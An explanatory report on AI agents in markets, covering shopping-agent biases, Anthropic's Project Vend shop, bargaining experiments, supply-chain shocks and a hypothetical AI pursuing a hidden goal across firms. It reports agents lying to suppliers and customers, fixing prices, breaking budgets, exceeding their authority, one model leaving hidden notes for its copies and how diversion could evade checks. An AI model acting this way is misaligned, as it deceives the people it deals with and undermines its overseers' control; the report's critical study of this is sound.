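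Agents never chose some of the products, including two brands of stapler. A few human buyers would probably have liked them, although Allouah and colleagues did not run the test on people. Real users would also give their agents more specific requests, which should spread purchases across more products.

Sellers can tailor product descriptions to these buyers. The researchers had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

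In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of six kinds of wording, so all six looked equally powerful. But the price increases showed that their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Some sentences, such as a claim that 10,000 customers had bought the product, may be useful information if true. Others only rephrased a fact, such as by saying that nine in ten buyers keep the product rather than that one in ten returns it.

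An agent that can talk to sellers may buy before it has compared them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In a test with three businesses, most models accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although GPT-4.1 favoured the first offer over the third by a factor of only 4.5 when it hired contractors. A business selling to such agents would gain more from replying faster than from offering a better price. If the three offers were equally good, though, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first.

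There is clearer evidence that longer lists do harm. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and some contacted ones that did not sell what the customer wanted. Longer lists also hurt buyers in the freight market, but there it was because the agents all found the same good option.

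A position bias measured on one platform may not hold on another. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had clear position biases in the mock shop, where the agent bought directly from the page. In Magentic Marketplace, where the agent could question businesses before buying, both models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results. Ezaki and colleagues also found no clear difference between fixed and shuffled lists.

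### Platforms and sellers exploiting the same bias

A platform decides which products appear at the top, and sellers decide how to describe them. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) argues that each can learn separately to exploit the same biased buyer, and that together they do more harm than the sum of the harms each does alone. "Vertical" refers to their different positions in the chain between producer and customer. This use of "tacit collusion" is broader than usual, because a platform and its sellers are not rivals and neither needs to threaten the other.

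Affonso tested the idea with one platform and six sellers, all controlled by Q-learning programs. The platform learns how much weight to give sellers' payments when it ranks products, and whether to use badges and decoys (unattractive options that make another product look better). Sellers learn how much to pay for a high rank and how far to slant their descriptions. The buyer is a formula that scores products on quality and price, then adds bonuses for rank, badges and slanted wording. Affonso based these bonuses on published measurements of language models, including those from the mock shop.

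| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. If the two effects simply added up, the loss would be 17.4%, so about 20 percentage points come from their combination. When the platform ranks by quality, good products get the top places. Their sellers earn more per sale and can afford to polish their descriptions, so slanted wording steers buyers towards better products. When the platform ranks only by payment, the seller of a poor product can buy the top place, where slanted wording works best. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% under quality ranking to 18.6% when both sides learned.

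The platform's ranking rule therefore matters most. In separate tests, Affonso fixed the rule and let only the sellers learn. Their behaviour still helped consumers when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking, but greatly harmed them when payments alone decided it. Affonso did not test any weights in between, so the harm could begin at any of them.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the simulated buyer was built. In the paper's formula, the best product scores only about 0.05 points higher than the worst on quality and price combined, while first place on the list adds 1.30 points. Even without any biases, this buyer would choose the best product only about 6% more often than the worst. The agents in the mock shop responded far more strongly to merit, and an extra tenth of a star raised a product's chances of being chosen by half or more. Affonso calibrated the rank bonus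 to Claude Sonnet 4, which chose from the top row 77% of the time, but Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash would do so only about 59% of the time. The simulation gives a plausible account of how the harm could arise, but it can't reliably estimate how large the harm would be with real agents.

Affonso also set each seller's price by a fixed formula, so a good seller that lost its place on the page could not win buyers back with a discount. The simulation therefore leaves out the price changes that helped disperse the crowd in the freight market.

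### When does crowding correct itself?

The freight market was unusually well suited to correcting itself. The favourite carrier filled up within hours, and its price rose overnight. Every agent saw the new price and had to choose again the next day, and other carriers had space for the shippers that left.

Mass-produced goods often lack the first of these conditions. A maker of staplers can usually produce more, so a preference shared by thousands of agents need not cause a shortage. The maker may still raise its price, and how much it can do so before buyers leave depends on their biases. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller that wins the "Overall Pick" badge could charge GPT-4.1 agents 65% more, or Gemini agents 138% more, and still keep its sales. Higher prices would eventually send these buyers elsewhere, but only after they had paid much more than the product's merits justified.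 *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that evaluations of shopping agents should check whether buyers' gains survive once firms adjust their prices.

Correction over several weeks also doesn't help a buyer that has only one chance to buy. If fifty shops need heaters before a cold week and their agents all order from the same wholesaler, which shops have heaters to sell depends on the first-day rush.

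Without prices, agents may keep crowding the same resource indefinitely. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a shared resource, such as electricity, that could supply only one or two of them. The agents knew the limit and saw recent demand, but they could not communicate, and nothing became more expensive when too many asked.

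If four agents share two units and each flips a coin to decide whether to ask for one, more than two will ask in about 31% of rounds. For three agents sharing one unit, each asking a third of the time at random, the figure is 26%. The smaller language models overloaded the system in 54% of rounds and the larger ones in 73%. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents reasoning similarly from the same history. If demand was low last round, for example, every agent can conclude that now is a good time to ask. They also warn that other settings differed between the tests of large and small models, so the experiment does not establish that more capable models cause more overloads. Many agents were also given different personalities, such as cautious or optimistic, so the experiment is weaker evidence about identical buyers than the freight simulation.

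Showing free capacity would not necessarily solve this problem. It worked in the freight market because the shippers chose one after another, and each saw what was left. If all fifty agents had read the list at once, they would all have seen that the favourite was empty, and could all have chosen it. A platform could avoid this by letting agents reserve space in turn, or by assigning scarce places at random.

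## What do AI agents do when they run a business or spend money?

The shippers' agents in the freight market made one choice a day. An agent that runs a whole business has to spend months finding suppliers, setting prices, answering customers and keeping track of its money, and it can make costly mistakes at any of these tasks. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has tried having an agent run a business with real goods and customers. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations.

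### An AI agent runs a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also played the wholesalers. The agent was instructed to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

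The shop lost money, most sharply on metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs, so it sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

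Customers could get lower prices by asking for them. The agent handed out discount codes, gave away some items and offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up almost all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to such requests. The agent did refuse employees' requests for harmful items. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain this episode.

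Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also made it check costs and delivery times before answering a product request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. But it changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so the effect of each is unknown.

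Another change was less successful. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why the chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper. These shared blind spots weakened supervision within the business, and shared errors across rival firms can harm a market.

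The agents also agreed to things that were illegal or outside their authority. An engineer asked to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January, and the chief executive agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price turned out higher, and the engineer would pay the shop if it turned out lower. The United States banned such onion contracts in 1958, but neither agent raised the problem until another employee did. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

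Many of these customers were colleagues trying to trick the agent for fun, so the agent would probably have had less trouble in an ordinary office. But a firm that trades with strangers would have to expect some of them to try the same tricks to make money.

### Agents that trade on people's behalf

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a second-hand market for 69 of its employees in which agents did all the bargaining. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became that agent's instructions, so there was no general order to maximise profit. Each agent had $100 to spend and closed deals without asking its owner.

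Over one week, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods. Most participants were satisfied, but one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Asking him first would have prevented the mistake.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods. Nobody carried out the deals from these versions, so their results are simulated, though based on real people's possessions and wishes. In two of the versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus.

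People with an Opus agent made about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices their owners had chosen.

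The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice. Participants gave Haiku's deals an average rating of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. A firm that buys the same part every week could detect a weak agent by comparing prices, which someone selling one bike cannot do.

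### Agents that break their budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents respect a spending limit when they bargain. Pairs of agents negotiated the prices of 50 products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers told the buyer's agent to get the lowest possible price and to reject any offer above its budget. They told the seller's agent to maximise profit without going below the wholesale cost, which only the seller knew. The table shows how often agents broke these limits, as a percentage, for six of the nine models.

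| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The rates are averages over five budgets, from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the list price, so the rates under tighter budgets must have been higher than these averages. When the budget was below the wholesale cost, the only correct result was no deal, but some agents kept haggling until the rounds ran out instead of walking away.

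When budgets were generous, some buyers' agents revealed them early, the seller then asked for more than the list price, and the buyer paid it. Average discounts were also almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budget than with the tightest. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price cannot buy at a small discount.

Zhu and colleagues found that using a weaker model cost sellers more than buyers. Compared with bargaining between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. The paper describes the sellers' loss as lost profit, but these figures are the drop in price. The drop in profit would be much larger. If a kettle that costs the seller $10 sells for $12 instead of $14, the price falls by 14% and the profit by half.

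In the employees' market, having the weaker model cost buyers and sellers about equally. The products in the bargaining experiment had a published list price, which may have protected buyers with weaker models, whereas a second-hand bike has no list price. The nine models Zhu and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

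Andon Labs also tests newer models in simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. The agent starts with $500. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its instruction to "do whatever it takes" to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible, which is much more permissive than the wording used in the real shop. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

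In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record average balance of about $8,018, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. It did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had paid a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and recruited them into an arrangement with prices of $2.50 and $3.00, according to Claude World. The record balance comes from the version without rivals, so those agreements cannot explain it.

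Later models do not show a steady improvement. In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had stopped the other practices. It also earned less than its predecessor, though not necessarily because it was more honest. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem, because at its highest setting the model produced about five times as much reasoning text, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot more.

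The deception returned in June with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. In the competitive version, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

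In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete as sellers in a simulation of one year. They could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 for a drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). The one-cent difference made it the cheapest seller and reduced its profit on each drink by only 1.5%.

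*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and waited a week before saying so. It offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, and it lied to suppliers about having better offers. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

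When an agent breaks a price agreement, it hurts the rival that trusted the agreement and usually helps customers, though they saved only one cent when the price was $2.14. The number of broken agreements therefore measures how far other firms can trust an agent to keep its promises. Customers are harmed when price agreements last and when refunds never arrive.

Anthropic had reported days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because an agent may behave well in a standard safety test and badly when its instructions reward only the final balance. The models had also identified the setting as a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, and may have treated it as a game. This does not reassure Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, because nobody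 has shown that a model can reliably distinguish a test from a real business. He explained in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that his company has since given agents real businesses to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

### Price agreements over a chat channel

AI agents have also fixed prices in settings other than vending machines. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. In each of eight rounds, every seller submitted a sealed asking price and every buyer a sealed bid. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices, so a seller that asked 40 and a buyer that bid 64 would trade at 52. The agents could also message one another, though nobody told them to.

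The agents' instructions were to maximise total profit. The instructions also described each agent "solely as an execution algorithm" and left risk checks to another system, which may have discouraged an agent from considering the law. Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the group had pushed the price from 66 to 83.

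Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek-R1 in 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and Claude Opus 4 in 36%. An earlier version of Grok had the lowest share of the 13 models, at 19%.

These percentages call for some caution because the judge was one of the models in the auction, and it also gave high scores to sellers that arranged prices privately with a buyer. Such arrangements defeat the purpose of sealed bids, but buyers and sellers routinely agree on prices in most markets. The researchers also report no comparison with the same auction without messages, so the scores indicate how often agents tried to coordinate but not how much more buyers paid. The messages are still clearer evidence of an agreement than anything in the experiments where sellers could only watch each other's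 prices.

### Different failures need different remedies

Many of the real shop's losses came from incompetence, such as selling cubes without checking their cost. Better models, records and procedures can reduce such errors, and seem to have done so in the second phase. A firm also has a good chance of noticing these errors, because they lower its profits.

Writing a budget into an agent's instructions did not reliably prevent overspending. Ordinary software can prevent it by refusing any payment above the budget. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic never gave the agent access to a payment system, so a person had to approve each purchase. Such controls work only for limits that software or a person can check. A payment cap would not have prevented the onion contract, which was illegal at any price, or stopped a buyer from paying more than the list price while staying within its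 budget.

Profitable misconduct is harder to deal with because it makes the owner's accounts look better and a more capable agent may be better at it. Anthropic describes no case of it in its real shop or second-hand market. But the shop had no competitor to collude with, and both trials used models older than Opus 4.6, so they are weak evidence that newer agents would behave honestly with real money.

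TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommends adding explicit limits to any instruction to maximise profit, including bans on making false claims to suppliers and coordinating prices with competitors. These limits are sensible and easy to add, but the auction researchers left testing such a ban to future work, and agents that break a written budget might also break a written ban.

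Firms would therefore also need to monitor their agents. When Andon Labs had only a few real vending machines, its staff could read almost every conversation with customers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). They could not read all of the agents' reasoning and actions, so they had other AI agents look for problems. The AI chief executive in Project Vend was lenient, which suggests that a supervising agent should not simply be another copy of the model it supervises.

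A firm can also stop its pricing agent from messaging competitors. That would have blocked the agreements in the auction and the vending simulation, but agents could still keep prices high just by watching each other's prices.

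## Could a failure spread through a whole market or supply chain?

A shop agent that sells metal cubes below cost loses its own shop's money, but a mistake can also hurt other firms if they react to it or depend on the firm that made it. One example involving automated decisions is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 40 minutes. No language models took part, but records of individual trades show which kinds of traders bought and sold as prices fell.

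### The flash crash of 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in the market. Staff from two regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report, released that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The table gives their sequence of events in New York time.

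| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | Its selling program sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price stabilises and then starts to recover |
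| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Hadfield and Koh put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

The fund group's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, as if heavy trading meant that the market could absorb more. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts among themselves and volume rose to 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to keep them.

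Fast traders could absorb only a small part of the selling. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, identifies 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which trade constantly and rarely hold much for long. These accounts did about a third of all E-mini trading in the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They and the slower intermediaries combined held no more than 6,000. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

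Traders who moved in and out of larger positions took most of the difference. Many were probably buying cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares, which passed the pressure on to the share market. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. Some shares had so few buyers left that they traded at absurd prices.

Automated trading therefore contributed to the crash, but the trading records do not show that high-frequency traders started it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not significantly change how they traded as the price fell. Their usual trading could still worsen the fall. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped significantly further. The CyberCat Institute calls high-speed trading a major contributing cause, which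 is defensible if that term includes the fund's selling program.

The official report is not independent of the study, because the regulators drew on an early version of it. American authorities also alleged in 2015 that a trader in London had contributed by placing large sell orders he did not intend to fill.

Automation may also have helped stop the fall. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds when a chain of stop orders threatened to push the E-mini beyond a set range, and the price stabilised afterwards. The timing suggests the pause gave buyers a chance to return, although a single event cannot prove it.

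### How shocks travel between firms

In a supply chain, a shock spreads through missing goods and lost orders. If the maker of heating elements stops work, the kettle factory cannot finish its kettles and the wholesaler runs out. The factory also stops buying plastic handles, so the handle maker loses sales even though its own plant is fine. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) report that Barrot and Sauvagnat studied natural disasters in the United States and found that losses spread to other suppliers in this way only when the missing part was specialised and hard to replace.

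Carvalho and colleagues measured the spread of a much larger shock, the earthquake that struck north-east Japan on March 11, 2011, and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. The researchers had records of who bought from whom for roughly half of all Japanese firms, including nearly all with more than five employees. They compared sales growth over the following year at firms with close trading links to the disaster area and at firms further away in the network.

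Growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, and 2.8 points lower at those firms' own customers. The shock also spread from customers to suppliers. Growth was 3.1 points lower at firms with a customer in the area, and 2.1 points lower at those firms' own suppliers. The effects weakened along the chain but reached beyond direct trading partners.

To estimate the national effect, the researchers fitted a model of the economy to these data. In the model, the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points. The links therefore account for more than half of the damage, though this split depends on the model. The economists Schnell and Weinstein attribute the long slump in industrial production to the loss of energy output after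 the disaster. Carvalho and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary.

Where a shock hits the network also matters. The same model implies a more than 10% chance that, within 30 years, an earthquake in the Tokai region, a hub of Japanese manufacturing, will cut growth by up to 2.17 percentage points.

An early version of the study, *Supply Chain Disruptions*, found that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading relationships. Replacing a partner limits the damage if an alternative exists and has spare capacity.

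### Would AI agents make the spread worse?

AI agents could make shocks spread faster through orders and prices, but they cannot speed up a factory's production. After a rumour of a shortage, agents at a hundred shops could order a wholesaler's entire stock of kettles within minutes, while the wholesaler would still need eight weeks to get more from the factory. Having a person approve orders once a day slows this rush, but it also slows the search for a replacement when a supplier really has failed.

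Similar agents are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose *n* shops forecast their sales, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ kettles, and the correlation between any two shops' errors is ρ. The variance of their combined error is

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If 100 shops each have a typical error of 10 kettles, their total error is typically 100 kettles when the errors are independent, about 330 when the errors have a correlation of 0.1, and 1,000 when they are identical. A wholesaler with enough spare stock for a hundred independent shops could therefore run out when the shops use similar agents whose errors are correlated.

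Correlated mistakes can also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices still reflect what people want when buyers' agents make mistakes, as long as each buyer is too small to move the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or if someone manipulates them all in the same way, prices may no longer reliably reflect what people want.

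The flash crash is a poor example of correlated errors among copied agents, though Hadfield and Koh cite it when they discuss that risk. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted accounts by how they traded and did not examine whether the accounts used similar software. The fall also began with one large seller, and intermediaries with limited capacity would have struggled to absorb its orders even if each had used different software.

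Low stocks let a disruption spread further. Suppose the maker of heating elements stops work for ten days. If the factory, the wholesaler and the shop each hold two days of stock, the factory is idle for eight days, the wholesaler has nothing to ship for six, and the shop has nothing to sell for four. With four days of stock at each tier, the shop never runs out. The CyberCat Institute argues that firms had cut their safety margins too far long before AI agents arrived, citing the *Ever Given*, a container ship that blocked the Suez Canal. An agent told only to reduce storage costs would cut stocks further. If its instructions also included a realistic cost for running out, it might hold more stock.

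Agents could also dampen a shock. An agent that compares suppliers in minutes could replace a failed supplier sooner than a person could, and spot a delay in time to reorder. Switching quickly would help less if every firm's agent chose the same replacement, as most shippers' agents did on the first day of the freight simulation. The agent bullwhip could turn a brief interruption into months of uneven orders.

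The evidence above does not show which of these effects is stronger. The earthquake data come from a time when people chose the suppliers. The Beer Game gives each player only one supplier, and no carrier in the freight simulation breaks down. A better test would shut down a supplier without warning and compare how quickly people, fixed rules and AI agents restored deliveries.

### Accident, conflict and collusion

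A failure can spread even if no agent intended it, so it needs different safeguards from one that agents cause on purpose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and whether they are supposed to cooperate.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate | A Beer Game team whose orders swing wildly |
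| Conflict | Agents have different goals and fail to cooperate | Two shops that inflate their orders during a shortage |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete | Two wholesalers' agents that both hold the price at $16 |

The report has no separate category for accidents. Miscoordination is the closest, but the flash crash does not fit it well because the fund and the fast traders never had a common goal. The crash is easier to describe using the report's seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures. One is destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops. Another is network effects, which include correlated failures and errors that pass from one agent to the next. The other five are private information, selection pressures, difficulty making credible promises, goals or abilities that emerge only in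 a group, and security weaknesses.

A remedy for one type of failure can make another worse. Hammond and colleagues list communication as a promising way to reduce miscoordination, but a channel that helps a factory and a wholesaler plan deliveries could also help two wholesalers fix prices. Making each agent loyal to its own firm does not prevent conflict, since the firms have different goals. In the shortage example, the two shops' agents come into conflict even though both do exactly what their owners asked.

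### One AI with its own goal

The CyberCat Institute also considers a deliberate failure, in which a single AI makes decisions for many firms and pursues a goal that nobody intended. It calls this scenario hypothetical and says readers can take it as a thought experiment or a warning. The institute says such an AI could "collude with itself", because it would be making decisions that everyone assumed were independent. This resembles collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, except that the firms using the AI would be among the victims.

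The AI might openly disrupt trade. The institute thinks that "very little intentional damage" could cause a recession deep enough to cripple society, though it expects humanity to recover because the AI would wreck the institutions it controlled. The Japanese earthquake casts doubt on whether so little damage could cause such a recession. It destroyed factories, killed nearly 20,000 people and led to a nuclear accident, yet it reduced national growth by an estimated half a percentage point. An AI could do more harm than the earthquake by acting everywhere at once or by targeting hubs, but its bad orders would not destroy factories.

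The institute considers slow diversion of resources much worse, since the AI could serve a secret goal for years while trade appeared normal. It points out that supply chains have already hidden a great deal, including the forced labour that is widespread in consumer electronics and the American government's purchases of materials for the first nuclear weapons.

For either version to work, the AI's goal would have to persist across many tasks and many firms' instructions. Copies of one model share dispositions, but this does not give them a common goal, and researchers disagree about whether language models have stable preferences. There is some evidence that training a model on one task can cause unintended changes in its behavior on unrelated tasks. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an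 assassin. Every copy of that model would have the same fault. But giving harmful answers to unrelated questions is very different from pursuing one plan for years.

The copies would also have to coordinate while working for different firms. Copies normally have no shared memory, though Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. In theory, agents might coordinate without messages. Programs that can read one another's code can cooperate in a one-off game in which each would normally gain by betraying the other, and copies of a model might predict one another in a similar way. They would first need to know that they were dealing with a copy, and AI agents have no general identity system they could use to check.

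The remaining assumption is that firms would fail to notice. This is more plausible without an identity system, because a firm may not know which model its supplier's agent uses. A firm might also have a copy of the same model check its agent's work, and such supervision can be weak, as the lenient AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop showed. Slow diversion would work only if checks failed for years, but open disruption would not need to stay hidden for long.

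There are good reasons to doubt that an agent's diversion of goods would go unnoticed. Firms compare their stock counts with their invoices, so a kettle that was paid for but never arrived leaves a gap. Suppose a shop's monthly counts are typically off by 50 kettles in either direction, and its agent diverts 10 a month. Averaged over *n* months, the counting error shrinks to about 50/√n, so the shop would need about 100 months of records before the missing 10 were twice the typical error. An auditor with records from 100 such shops would have the same amount of evidence after one month, if the shops' counting errors were independent. A diversion large enough to matter would therefore be much easier to find across many firms than within one, but firms in a supply chain are usually reluctant to share confidential data.

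Different firms also use different models, which would limit how much of a chain one AI could control. An honest agent at a supplier could reveal a false order by asking the buyer to confirm it. The diverted goods are physical, so people have to load them, store them and put them to use, and any of these people could ask who the customer is.

The institute's historical examples only partly address these objections. They show that large flows of goods can go unnoticed when each participant sees a small part of the chain. But the American weapons programme had a government's money and legal powers, and forced labour persists without any single organiser. Neither example shows that an AI could direct goods to a secret purpose for years without people knowingly helping it.

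## How is a simulated market of AI agents built?

In a simulation, a researcher can cut off an industry's supply of parts to see how its AI agents react, which nobody would do to a real industry. Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021) note in *Will bots take over the supply chain?* that developers often need to build such a simulation before they can design a working system of agents.

In a made-up example, four suppliers sell heating elements to twelve kettle factories for a year, and in week 21 the suppliers suddenly cannot make enough.

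### The question, the rules and the timing

The researcher starts by choosing a question and the harm to measure. Wu, Peng and colleagues warn in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) that a model meant to capture everything can become too vague or too complicated to give a useful result. In the parts market, the question is whether a shortage does more harm when the same language model makes every firm's decisions. Harm here means that factories go without parts or pay too much for them. The simulation can therefore leave out kettle shops, banks and trucks.

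| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Each factory's weekly need | 100 parts |
| Each factory's opening stock | 200 parts |
| Factory's loss from each missing part | $18 |
| Cost of storing a part for a week | $0.20 |
| Cost of making a part | $10 |
| Each supplier's capacity | 400 parts a week |
| Each supplier's capacity in weeks 21 to 24 | 200 parts a week |
| Length of a run | 52 weeks |

Each supplier has a capacity of 400 so that any three can serve all twelve factories, and a supplier that charges more than the others can lose all its sales. If each could make only 300, the factories would need all four, and any supplier could raise its price without losing every customer.

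The four suppliers set their prices at the same time. The twelve factories then order at the same time, and the parts arrive a week later. If the factories ordered one after another, the last ones could see which suppliers had sold out, as late shippers could in the freight-market simulation when the platform displayed free capacity. When orders exceed a supplier's stock, it divides its parts among the factories in proportion to how much each ordered. Unlike the Beer Game, the simulation can therefore show whether AI agents exaggerate their orders in a shortage.

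### What each agent sees and may do
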